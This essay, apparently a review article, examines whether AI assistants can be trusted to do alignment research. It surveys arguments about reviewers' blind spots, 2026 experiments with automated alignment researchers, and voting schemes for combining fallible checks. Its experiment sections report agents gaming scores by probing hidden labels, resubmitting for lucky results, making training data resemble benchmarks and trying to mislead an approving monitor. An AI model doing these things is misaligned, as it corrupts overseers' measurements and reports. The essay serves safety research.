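| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 31% | 111 |
| Ordinary, after training against her | 90% | 20% | 4% | 111 |
| Strict | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Very strict | 10% | 0.01% | 91% | 1,000 |

The strict reviewers turn down nine out of ten sound proposals and still end up with a much better collection. To make up for this, the assistant has to produce nine times as many proposals, as Leike suggested it could, and someone has to read them all. Strictness only helps if it catches the flaws that make proposals unsound. A reviewer who becomes half as likely to accept any proposal, sound or unsound, ends up with the same mixture as before. She also can't work out e from her own record, because the unsound proposals she accepted look sound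 to her.

One commenter on Leike's proposal imagined a much worse case, in which 2²⁰⁰ possible short documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A random promising document would then have about one chance in 10³⁰ of being correct, and selecting harder for documents that look promising wouldn't improve the odds. More careful reading would leave fewer promising documents. But according to a guess in a follow-up comment, even after Christiano had spent five years on the problem, 2¹⁵⁰ might remain, or about 10¹⁵ for every correct one.

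This argument is too strong, because it applies equally to people. As another participant pointed out, it implies that nearly everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive but wrong, however clever the person is. Researchers usually try to work out what is true and then write it down, rather than picking at random from all convincing documents. The reply was that people can therefore trust how they arrived at an idea as well as how it looks, whereas an AI might reach its conclusions quite differently and find it easier to fake reasoning that people can follow.

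The two sides also disagreed about careful reviewing. The defender agreed that when a review is short, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work, but he thought this would change rapidly with longer reviews in which well-informed critics look for holes. If he is right, developers could improve matters by training on a few thorough reviews instead of many quick ones.

Developers could also train the assistant to imitate existing alignment research, which would not reward it for fooling anyone. Carlsmith considers a model that imitates a top researcher, Bob, so well that people can trust it wherever they would trust Bob. This could produce a first assistant quickly, but nobody knows whether it would work without training on Bob's thoughts, or whether Bob has written enough to train on.

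### A client who can't tell that the work is bad

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the main obstacle to outsourcing the research is the people who commission it. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green or transparent ink. The expert explains at length that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

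Wentworth expects developers to be in the client's position. In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question, so its answer isn't its best estimate of what would happen. A colleague examines the network and correctly reports that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides they can trust the answer. The example fits the models of the time better than today's assistants, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be more subtle.

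Telling experts from confident frauds takes some expertise, so a client who lacks it can't solve the problem by choosing a better expert. The same applies to training, since a reviewer who can't distinguish expert reasoning from a good imitation will reward both. Worst of all, the client doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Developers normally improve a system by finding and fixing its failures, but here they wouldn't notice the failures.

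Wentworth considers two remedies. The first is better interfaces, which can prevent some mistakes. In one old story, pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land because its lever looked just like the one for the flaps. They stopped after someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, so Wentworth mainly advises people who hope to use AI for alignment research to become better at alignment themselves, especially at the parts that concern systems much smarter than people. Even partial knowledge should make them more likely to notice an error.

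A commenter objected, much as Leike had, that people who can't recognise a good idea have the same problem with human research. But an AI's proposal, unlike a colleague's, may have been selected from thousands for its ability to get past reviewers.

Another reply was that people who want to hand the problem to AI usually have not tried very hard to understand it. A commenter who hopes to automate alignment research rejected this description. Like Hubinger, he wants people to work on alignment now, partly so they can direct the automation later. He also thinks that if today's researchers could succeed with much more time, they would have a reasonable chance with many assistants of roughly human ability. Wentworth's advice is compatible with this version of bootstrapping.

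In a later review appended to the post, the reviewer finds Wentworth insufficiently charitable, because people can understand ideas they couldn't have invented, and developers could train an AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible. But the reviewer also argues that developers who are amateurs at alignment can't reliably test whether good explanations in training carry over to alignment research, and that a reckless company might ask its AI for a plan and then carry it out just as recklessly. The reviewer thinks outsourcing could be somewhat useful to a company that moves one step at a time and has strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

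Wentworth went further in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He believes most things in his house, from the refrigerator to the flip-flops, have flaws that buyers don't notice and that manufacturers therefore have no reason to fix. He expects alignment work from AI to be bad in the same way, though he gives it some chance of success. He thinks Christiano is more optimistic because Christiano believes checking is generally easy. One reader thought this misrepresented Christiano, who considers hiring difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at a job.

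Another objection was that a refrigerator's hidden flaws matter to the argument only if building a better one would be easier than finding them. This is a good reason to buy a refrigerator, and perhaps to delegate alignment research, but it doesn't show that the result is safe to use, which depends on how hard the checking is in absolute terms. According to one reply, a single property is enough to block the plan if people's survival depends on it and nobody can verify it. One candidate is whether the system's concept of "human" matches people's in new situations.

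A reviewer can sometimes avoid hard judgments by rejecting any alignment proposal whose case isn't clear. Similarly, if she asks for a pile of sand at least six inches high and someone brings her one that measures 6.0000001 inches, she can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it with very precise instruments. Rejecting unclear proposals protects her when she knows she is unsure, but not when a proposal seems clear and is wrong.

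### Training an assistant to look for the truth

Critics also worry that an assistant can't learn to do research that its teachers don't know how to do, and would instead repeat their mistaken opinions in polished form. Joshua Clymer calls this problem "garbage-in, garbage-out". In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), he answers that people can reward good ways of forming beliefs without having the right beliefs themselves. He compares them to sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone towards the target but don't place it there.

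His procedure would work roughly as follows.

1. Developers give the AI research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. How student loan policies affect university enrolment is a better question than whether guns should be legal.
2. The graders score how well the AI responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties.
3. Developers train several AIs under slightly different conditions, so that they can debate one another.
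4. Developers hide everything published after, say, 2020 and test whether the AIs can forecast events better than people can and rediscover major research results.
5. If they can, developers ask them the questions that matter, such as whether to deploy a model.

The fourth step is the most convincing, because persuasive writing won't help an AI predict an event that has already happened. But the test would include only research results that people were able to recognise as important within a few years. An AI could do well on these and still mislead people about questions they can't settle.

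Clymer agrees that the procedure fails if the AI is badly misaligned, for example if its real aim is human approval. Such an AI would seem to look for the truth for as long as graders could tell the difference. He believes developers mainly need assistants that try to do their job about as earnestly as people do and can keep doing so as the work gets harder. The assistants might monitor one another for signs of change, and people would only have to start this process.

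In the comments, a critic explained that the worry is about work with subtle faults that make it hard to tell from good work. He found it difficult to use language models for mathematics or unusual algorithms, because finding and fixing their mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work himself. Clymer replied that an AI that really tries to improve its work will find any such mistakes that people would find. That seems right, but the graders would need to know that the AI is really trying.

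Another commenter pointed out that speeding up alignment research is a much lower bar than deferring to AI entirely. He estimated that AIs that can do week-long machine learning tasks but have no interesting ideas might make safety work five to ten times as fast. People would still interpret the results.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith also thinks developers should begin with the work that is easier to check. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it, whereas Cotton-Barratt classified alignment work by what the agents do. In the simplest kind, the reviewer checks whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. In what he calls normal science, the reviewer asks whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. He includes mathematics here because people are good at checking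 proofs. In conceptual research, no experiment or proof can settle the matter in time, so people can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can check it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

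The proposed honesty method raises all three kinds of question. The reviewer can see whether the smaller model's scores improved. She can run a new experiment to test the assistant's explanation of why they improved. But she may have no safe way to test whether a much more capable model would stay honest when it had a strong reason to lie.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science in alignment, since people have a good record of judging such work in other fields. Experiments on AI models are also unusually convenient, because researchers can look inside the models, change them and repeat a test at the speed of a computer. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where experts often disagree for a long time.

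He would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. Automated researchers could, for instance:

- have two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer ends up choosing the right one;
- put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people find them;
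- build a simple simulated civilisation, ask AIs to predict its future, and run it forward to see who was right;
- train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems that they can't.

These experiments evaluate the assistant as well as its work. If researchers could see from a network's internals that an assistant was doing its best, they could put some trust in work they couldn't fully check. A scheming assistant could distort much of this evidence, so all of it depends on detecting or preventing scheming.

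AI help may also have limits that more experiments can't remove. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided the task into small pieces and listened to AIs debate it. Alignment researchers might be equally unable to evaluate superhuman research. But to get the first assistant, they only have to evaluate work at the level of the best people in their field, which should be substantially easier.

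Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that companies want AI to develop products and cure diseases, which are also hard to evaluate, so they will spend heavily on learning to evaluate such work. A commenter doubted that companies would need to learn this. They could reward an AI for making a billion dollars, and wait an extra year for the police or the public to discover anything underhand. Carlsmith had already noted that training an AI this way would be slow, but the objection shows that companies can profit from AI without learning to evaluate its reasoning. Alignment researchers would have no measurable outcome equivalent to profit.

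### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest assistants would make mistakes that are harder to find than human mistakes. Human scientists also make mistakes that whole fields fail to notice. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Experiments eventually corrected them, but alignment researchers may not get the chance to be corrected this way.

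Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but training optimises an AI's work for approval much more heavily. An AI assistant may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an assistant that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who knew to look would catch this immediately. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so details that no reviewer would think to check might also reveal a test's purpose.

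Assistants could also produce far more research than people, and reviewers under pressure to keep up would miss more. Later, assistants may also invent the measures developers use to judge other research. A flaw in a widely used measure could do more damage than a flaw in a single paper, because it would affect all the work that tried to score better on that measure. A correct method for aligning a superintelligence might also depend on concepts or patterns that people can't follow at all, and reviewers would then be unable to tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

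These are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and exaggerated claims about unfinished work as evidence that current models make many errors, but they acknowledge that people still catch many of them fairly easily. Research done by an AI is also easier to check in some ways than research done by a person. A reviewer can have an AI repeat a project twenty times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, which she couldn't do with a human colleague. Repetition would reveal careless mistakes, though not ones that the AI makes every time.

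### Whether easier tasks or AI help would solve this

If human approval is an unreliable guide on the hardest tasks, developers could train the assistant on easier ones and hope that it also does the hard ones well. Bowkis and colleagues see a basic difficulty with this. Suppose developers want an assistant that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task that seems closely related and that they can mark automatically. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the assistant will learn to predict the results of flawed tests, and the developers won't find out unless they can judge the experiments it designs.

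Good results on other tasks that lack clear criteria are not very reassuring either. Models have become good at writing, for example, but people are fairly reliable judges of writing, so developers could train for it directly. Bowkis and colleagues think developers need either a theory that predicts how training on one task affects performance on another, or a better way to judge the hard task itself.

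Carlsmith's physics experiment might support such a theory if models behaved predictably at each new level of difficulty. Its weakness is the last step, from problems people can mark to problems they can't. A model might start to behave differently at that point because people could no longer penalize it for hidden errors.

Scalable oversight would have to provide a better way to judge the hard task. Most proposals break a question into smaller ones that people can answer, which works well if the smaller questions are easy. But to assess the honesty method, someone still has to judge how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that however finely they divide the problem. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the division helps whenever people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.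 The answers also have to be combined into one judgement, which existing methods do poorly when the answers depend on one another.

Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to find out how much such methods help. Researchers could give non-specialists AI help with tasks that otherwise only specialists can judge, then compare their verdicts with the specialists'. They could also hold a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team searches for them with AI help. The share of errors missed would let developers estimate how many unsound proposals their reviewers accept, at least for the kinds of error that the first team thought to hide.

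## What automated alignment researchers have done in experiments

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of judging research by choosing problems that a computer can score. Researchers at Anthropic did this twice in 2026, and both times AI agents scored higher than human experts. A Princeton-led group instead gave agents open-ended questions and had experts grade the answers, and the agents failed.

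### A weak model that teaches a stronger one

In weak-to-strong training, the weak model stands in for people, and the strong model stands in for a future AI whose work people can't reliably judge. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. It would repeat the mistakes if it simply copied the labels, but a good method may still bring out what it learned in pretraining.

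Researchers measure this with a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (best possible strong model − weak model)

Each term is a model's accuracy on the same test, and "best possible" means the strong model after training on correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right, the strong model gets 75% with a new method, and the best possible is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

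*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) tested whether Claude could find better methods than people. The strong model had four billion parameters and its teacher had half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

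The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. The agents then chose their own experiments and shared findings and code on a forum. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic. A fixed workflow also hurt performance, because it made the agents run full experiments before they had tried a small test of the idea.

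One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only half of the training examples. It chose those whose labels fit the strong model's internal representation of the data, for instance because the model represented them much like other examples with the same label. Wen and colleagues found some of the ideas alien but could still follow them, and checking the solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, although the human researchers also had correct answers to check against.

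Those correct answers are the main difference between the experiment and the problem it represents. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time received a score based on the true labels. Nobody will have true labels for work that people can't judge, so the score of 0.97 matters less than whether a method found this way works elsewhere.

The best method did quite well, reaching 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code after some adjustment of its settings. The second method the researchers tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were poor on code.

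The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method in its announcement, but according to the full report it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may be untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used a poor way of getting Sonnet's own guesses. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

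A method that worked across many subjects would be very useful for bootstrapping. Anthropic chose the problem partly because developers could use such a method to train agents to evaluate research that has no clear score.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also searched for ways to score well without doing the task. They found several:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher.
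- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted the programs by which AI model had written them, since some models were right more often.
- Agents repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Agents changed a single prediction, submitted again and looked at whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

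Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they caught a trick.

Some of the shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data, because both contained the same accidental patterns. Testing a method on somewhat harder problems of the same kind may therefore fail to expose a shortcut. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

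The forum might also give one agent influence over the others' work. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studies this with two agents in the same environment. The agents can't talk directly, so one can sway the other only through the findings it publishes, the results it leaves out and how promising it makes its own approach look.

### Ten failures with a number attached

Chen and colleagues had agents work directly on making models behave better, rather than on weak-to-strong training, which is a stand-in for an alignment problem. The team chose ten failures: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), obedience to instructions hidden in documents, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, they picked an open model with two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room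 to improve.

The search for a fix went as follows.

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 began working on it in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
3. Monitors, again running on Opus 4.8, read the agent's code. They rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model, and any paper that didn't match its code.
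4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result and started again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores on them with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

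By this measure, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour in another.

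These checks are stronger than the ones Wen and colleagues had, but the unseen benchmarks were deliberately similar to those the agents had used. Chen and colleagues regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and they required each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as the agents' benchmarks. The results therefore show that the fixes work in new situations of the same type, but not that a model trained not to lie under pressure is more honest in general.

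Although the fixes were meant to improve alignment, they also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the researchers' check for lost abilities because it used only a few hundred test questions, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the ten drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all of them were.

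When Anthropic announced the study in August, it claimed in the title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. Chen and colleagues later dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They also added "largely" to a statement that the methods preserve general capability. The new title describes the results better, because the agents could work only on failures that people had already noticed, defined and learned to measure.

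### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human competitors were 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

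Chen and colleagues implemented and scored the people's ideas as written, without showing them any results, while the agents could learn from every attempt and keep the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

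The agents' lead is much larger over the average human idea than over the best one. On deception, their method closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine them, rather than treating this as a direct contest.

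A second comparison better tests whether the agents need human ideas. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the scores were similar. But both groups could read the same published research, and the agents relied on it heavily, mostly working very persistently to improve methods that people had already invented. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one known technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

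An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

### A weaker Claude model improves a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to one round of bootstrapping. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. This early version had been trained on some alignment-related examples but had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, not change the training method.

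An automated alignment researcher tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two numbers were produced differently. Sonnet used Petri to choose its best solution, and the researchers then used Petri to score that solution. Anthropic's own training also has to deal with many problems besides these ten. The experiment shows that a weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one when it has an automatic score to guide it. It doesn't show that Sonnet could have produced a safe replacement for the released model, or that the process would keep working over several generations.

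### Less cheating, or better rules

After the main runs, a monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data to resemble the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some cases fit more than one category. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

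Chen and colleagues designed their environment to prevent the tricks that Wen and colleagues found. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't work out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time. This probably explains some of the low rate.

The count also includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its plans to misbehave. For example, one agent wrote that it could defend examples copied from a sycophancy test as a generic pattern if it varied the wording enough. A future agent might do the same without writing it down, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

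### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, gave it to an agent, and had an author of the paper review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is relevant to alignment. The other was about detecting changes in tables of data that could make a model's predictions unreliable.

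The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and money for computing. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They read the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When a few signals from inside a model didn't work, the other agent concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

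The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than starting again, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, which made them harder to pick out. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

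Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. The model used its whole budget in just over two days. It made better use of real data but failed in most of the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose as a possible bias. Before the experiment, their collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, and the results could change quickly.

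The way the agents failed is moderately encouraging for bootstrapping. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which helper agents misreported results. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about wrong work that looks right, and these papers looked wrong to their reviewers. But each reviewer had spent months on the same question, an advantage no reviewer will have on a new alignment problem.

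### Which parts of the work the agents did

Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into experiments, conceptual research and direct work on particular models. This division helps explain why the agents did much better in some studies than in others.

| Study | Type of work the agents did | What people had settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Experiments | The problem, the score, the data and the starting directions |
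| Chen and colleagues, open models | Experiments | The ten failures and how to measure them |
| Chen and colleagues, early Opus 4.8 | Direct alignment work | The failures, the audit and the training method |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Experiments, with some conceptual research | The question, the budget and the general standard for a good paper |

In the first three cases, people had already done the conceptual work, which is the hardest part to judge. Kirgis and colleagues left some of this work to the agents. The agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they did this badly.

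Newer work has had similar results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks, which Cotton-Barratt counts as conceptual work, and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents couldn't locate reward hacks well enough, which is a problem for any plan to have agents both build the next set of tests and find the cheating on them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent looks for the internal features that correspond to a given concept. The benchmark scores the agent against experts' choices, so people again decided what counts as a good answer.

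Cotton-Barratt thinks cheap automated experiments make good measures of alignment more valuable, because agents will soon be able to improve almost any metric people give them. But he warns that developers might be better at designing training that produces aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are, in which case choosing whatever scores best could leave them with a worse system than following their best judgement about how to train it. Chen and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they had agents improve a single benchmark and the result didn't carry over to other tests.

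### Whether any of the methods is robust

None of these studies produced a method that researchers have shown to be robust. Wen and colleagues' agents found better ways to use a particular weak teacher, but one of these gave no clear benefit in production. Chen and colleagues' agents made certain failures less common, which is useful but doesn't necessarily make them hard to find. Suppose a fix reduces a failure from one prompt in 20 to one in 1,000. An ordinary user will rarely see it, but somebody who tries 5,000 random prompts still has a better than 99% chance of finding it, and somebody who searches cleverly would need fewer.

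Petri searches for failures, but its conversations in this study lasted at most five turns. That is a much weaker search than the one that produced the fixes, in which five agents worked for up to two days. A fairer test would give a second team of agents the same time and computing power, and reward them for making the repaired model fail. If they always succeeded but needed more attempts than before, the first team's method would be better but still fragile. If they still couldn't make the model fail when given more time and computing power, that would be evidence of robustness, though it wouldn't explain why the method works.

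Researchers could also leave a whole mechanism out of training, for example by having agents train a model not to lie under pressure and then testing whether it lies on instruction. They could also train the repaired model at length on difficult tasks that reward only results, to see whether the old behaviour comes back. For weak-to-strong training, the important test uses a teacher that makes systematic mistakes, as people do on hard-to-supervise tasks, and a student that gains by exploiting those mistakes.

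Some of these tests would be slow. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. If each of 150 methods needed a three-day test, five agents working in parallel would take 90 days instead of two to try them all. The contest between two teams would be much easier to arrange. At $4 per agent-hour, five attacking agents working for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000 per failure, plus the cost of running the model under attack.

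## Combining many fallible checks into one safety judgement

A developer deciding whether to deploy the next model will have many results like these, none of which will settle the matter alone. Supporters of bootstrapping hope that enough imperfect checks can add up to a reliable judgement. Engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable parts, but only when the parts don't all fail for the same reason.

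### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable computer from components that sometimes malfunction.

1. Build three copies of a machine and give them the same input.
2. Send their outputs to a component that passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. He called this a majority organ.
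3. Treat the whole arrangement as one new machine, and repeat the process if it still isn't reliable enough.

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the majority organ malfunctions with probability ε. Then

new error rate = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and the majority organ malfunctions 1% of the time, the new machine is wrong 3.7% of the time. A second round reduces this to 1.4%, but no number of rounds will get it below 1%, because the last majority organ can always malfunction. If majority organs malfunction at least one time in six, repeated voting makes things worse until the output is no better than a coin toss.

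The method also requires too many components to be practical for long calculations. For a calculation with 160 consecutive steps, von Neumann estimated that it could require more components than there are electrons in the universe. He therefore designed a second scheme, which replaces each wire with a large bundle and reduces errors in the signal after each step. With components that malfunction 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 wires fail in about 3% of operations, and bundles of 10,000 in about three out of ten billion.

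These figures assume that errors are scattered at random across the bundle. Von Neumann had the machine shuffle the wires between steps, since otherwise it might keep repeating its mistakes. He also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume that every component had the same fixed chance of failure, whatever its input. That assumption is a much bigger problem for AI, because an input that makes one copy of a model fail may well make every copy fail.

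### Amplifying reliability and security

In 2016 Christiano applied the idea to AI systems that split a hard job among many copies of a weaker AI. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad copy can ruin the result, the job goes wrong almost 10% of the time. His remedy, reliability amplification, starts with an AI that rarely misbehaves and produces a slower system that misbehaves even less. In the basic version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks one at random from those with the most votes.

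If each of the three copies independently behaves badly with probability ε, at least two do so with probability about 3ε², which is 0.03% when ε is 1%. Exactly one copy behaves badly about 3% of the time. The system then reliably avoids harm only if the two good copies can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they can't, the system picks the bad proposal one time in three, and the failure rate is back to about 1%.

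Recognising good proposals is harder than comparing the outputs of von Neumann's machines, because a decision may have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, 99 answers are good and one is bad. Good copies that choose at random will rarely pick the same answer, so a simple majority vote doesn't help. His scheme also fails if the bad copy is much more capable than the others.

Voting can increase errors on questions that the AI usually gets wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. It starts with an AI that behaves badly on some inputs and aims to produce a system whose bad inputs are much harder for an attacker to find.

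Christiano suggested dividing the input among copies of an AI so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose the AI fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If a different copy reads each word of a sentence containing that phrase and answers the other copies' questions about it, the system may be able to understand the sentence without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would then have to trick the copies into producing the phrase themselves. Christiano later concluded that this technique can't work on its own. It was also meant to remove only the weaknesses an AI inherits from people, not those that training adds.

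### A blind spot that every reviewer shares

Suppose five reviewers each miss a serious flaw in a piece of research 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it in 0.1⁵ of cases, or once in 100,000. Now suppose that 2% of flaws are invisible to all five, but each reviewer still misses 10% of flaws overall. All five will then miss about 2% of flaws, which is 2,000 times as many, and even fifty reviewers with the same blind spot would still miss that 2%.

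Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about alignment methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they always fail together. To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai check seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or a model that starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.

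Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong training are the three easiest methods to use, and they share almost all their weaknesses. All three adjust a pretrained model and assume that judging work is easier than doing it.

A better combination might be debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think that together these could prevent almost all the failures on their list. But they also find that both methods fail if a model learns to behave well only in training. Of the seven methods they compare, only a proposed AI that would explain and predict but not pursue goals avoids this problem, and they expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models. Their comparison is theoretical, and they assess whether each weakness seems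 plausible but not how likely it is.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Several recent experiments have measured how independent AI reviewers' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Some of this overlap may be because one wrong answer was more tempting than the others, but a tempting wrong answer would mislead a panel of reviewers too.

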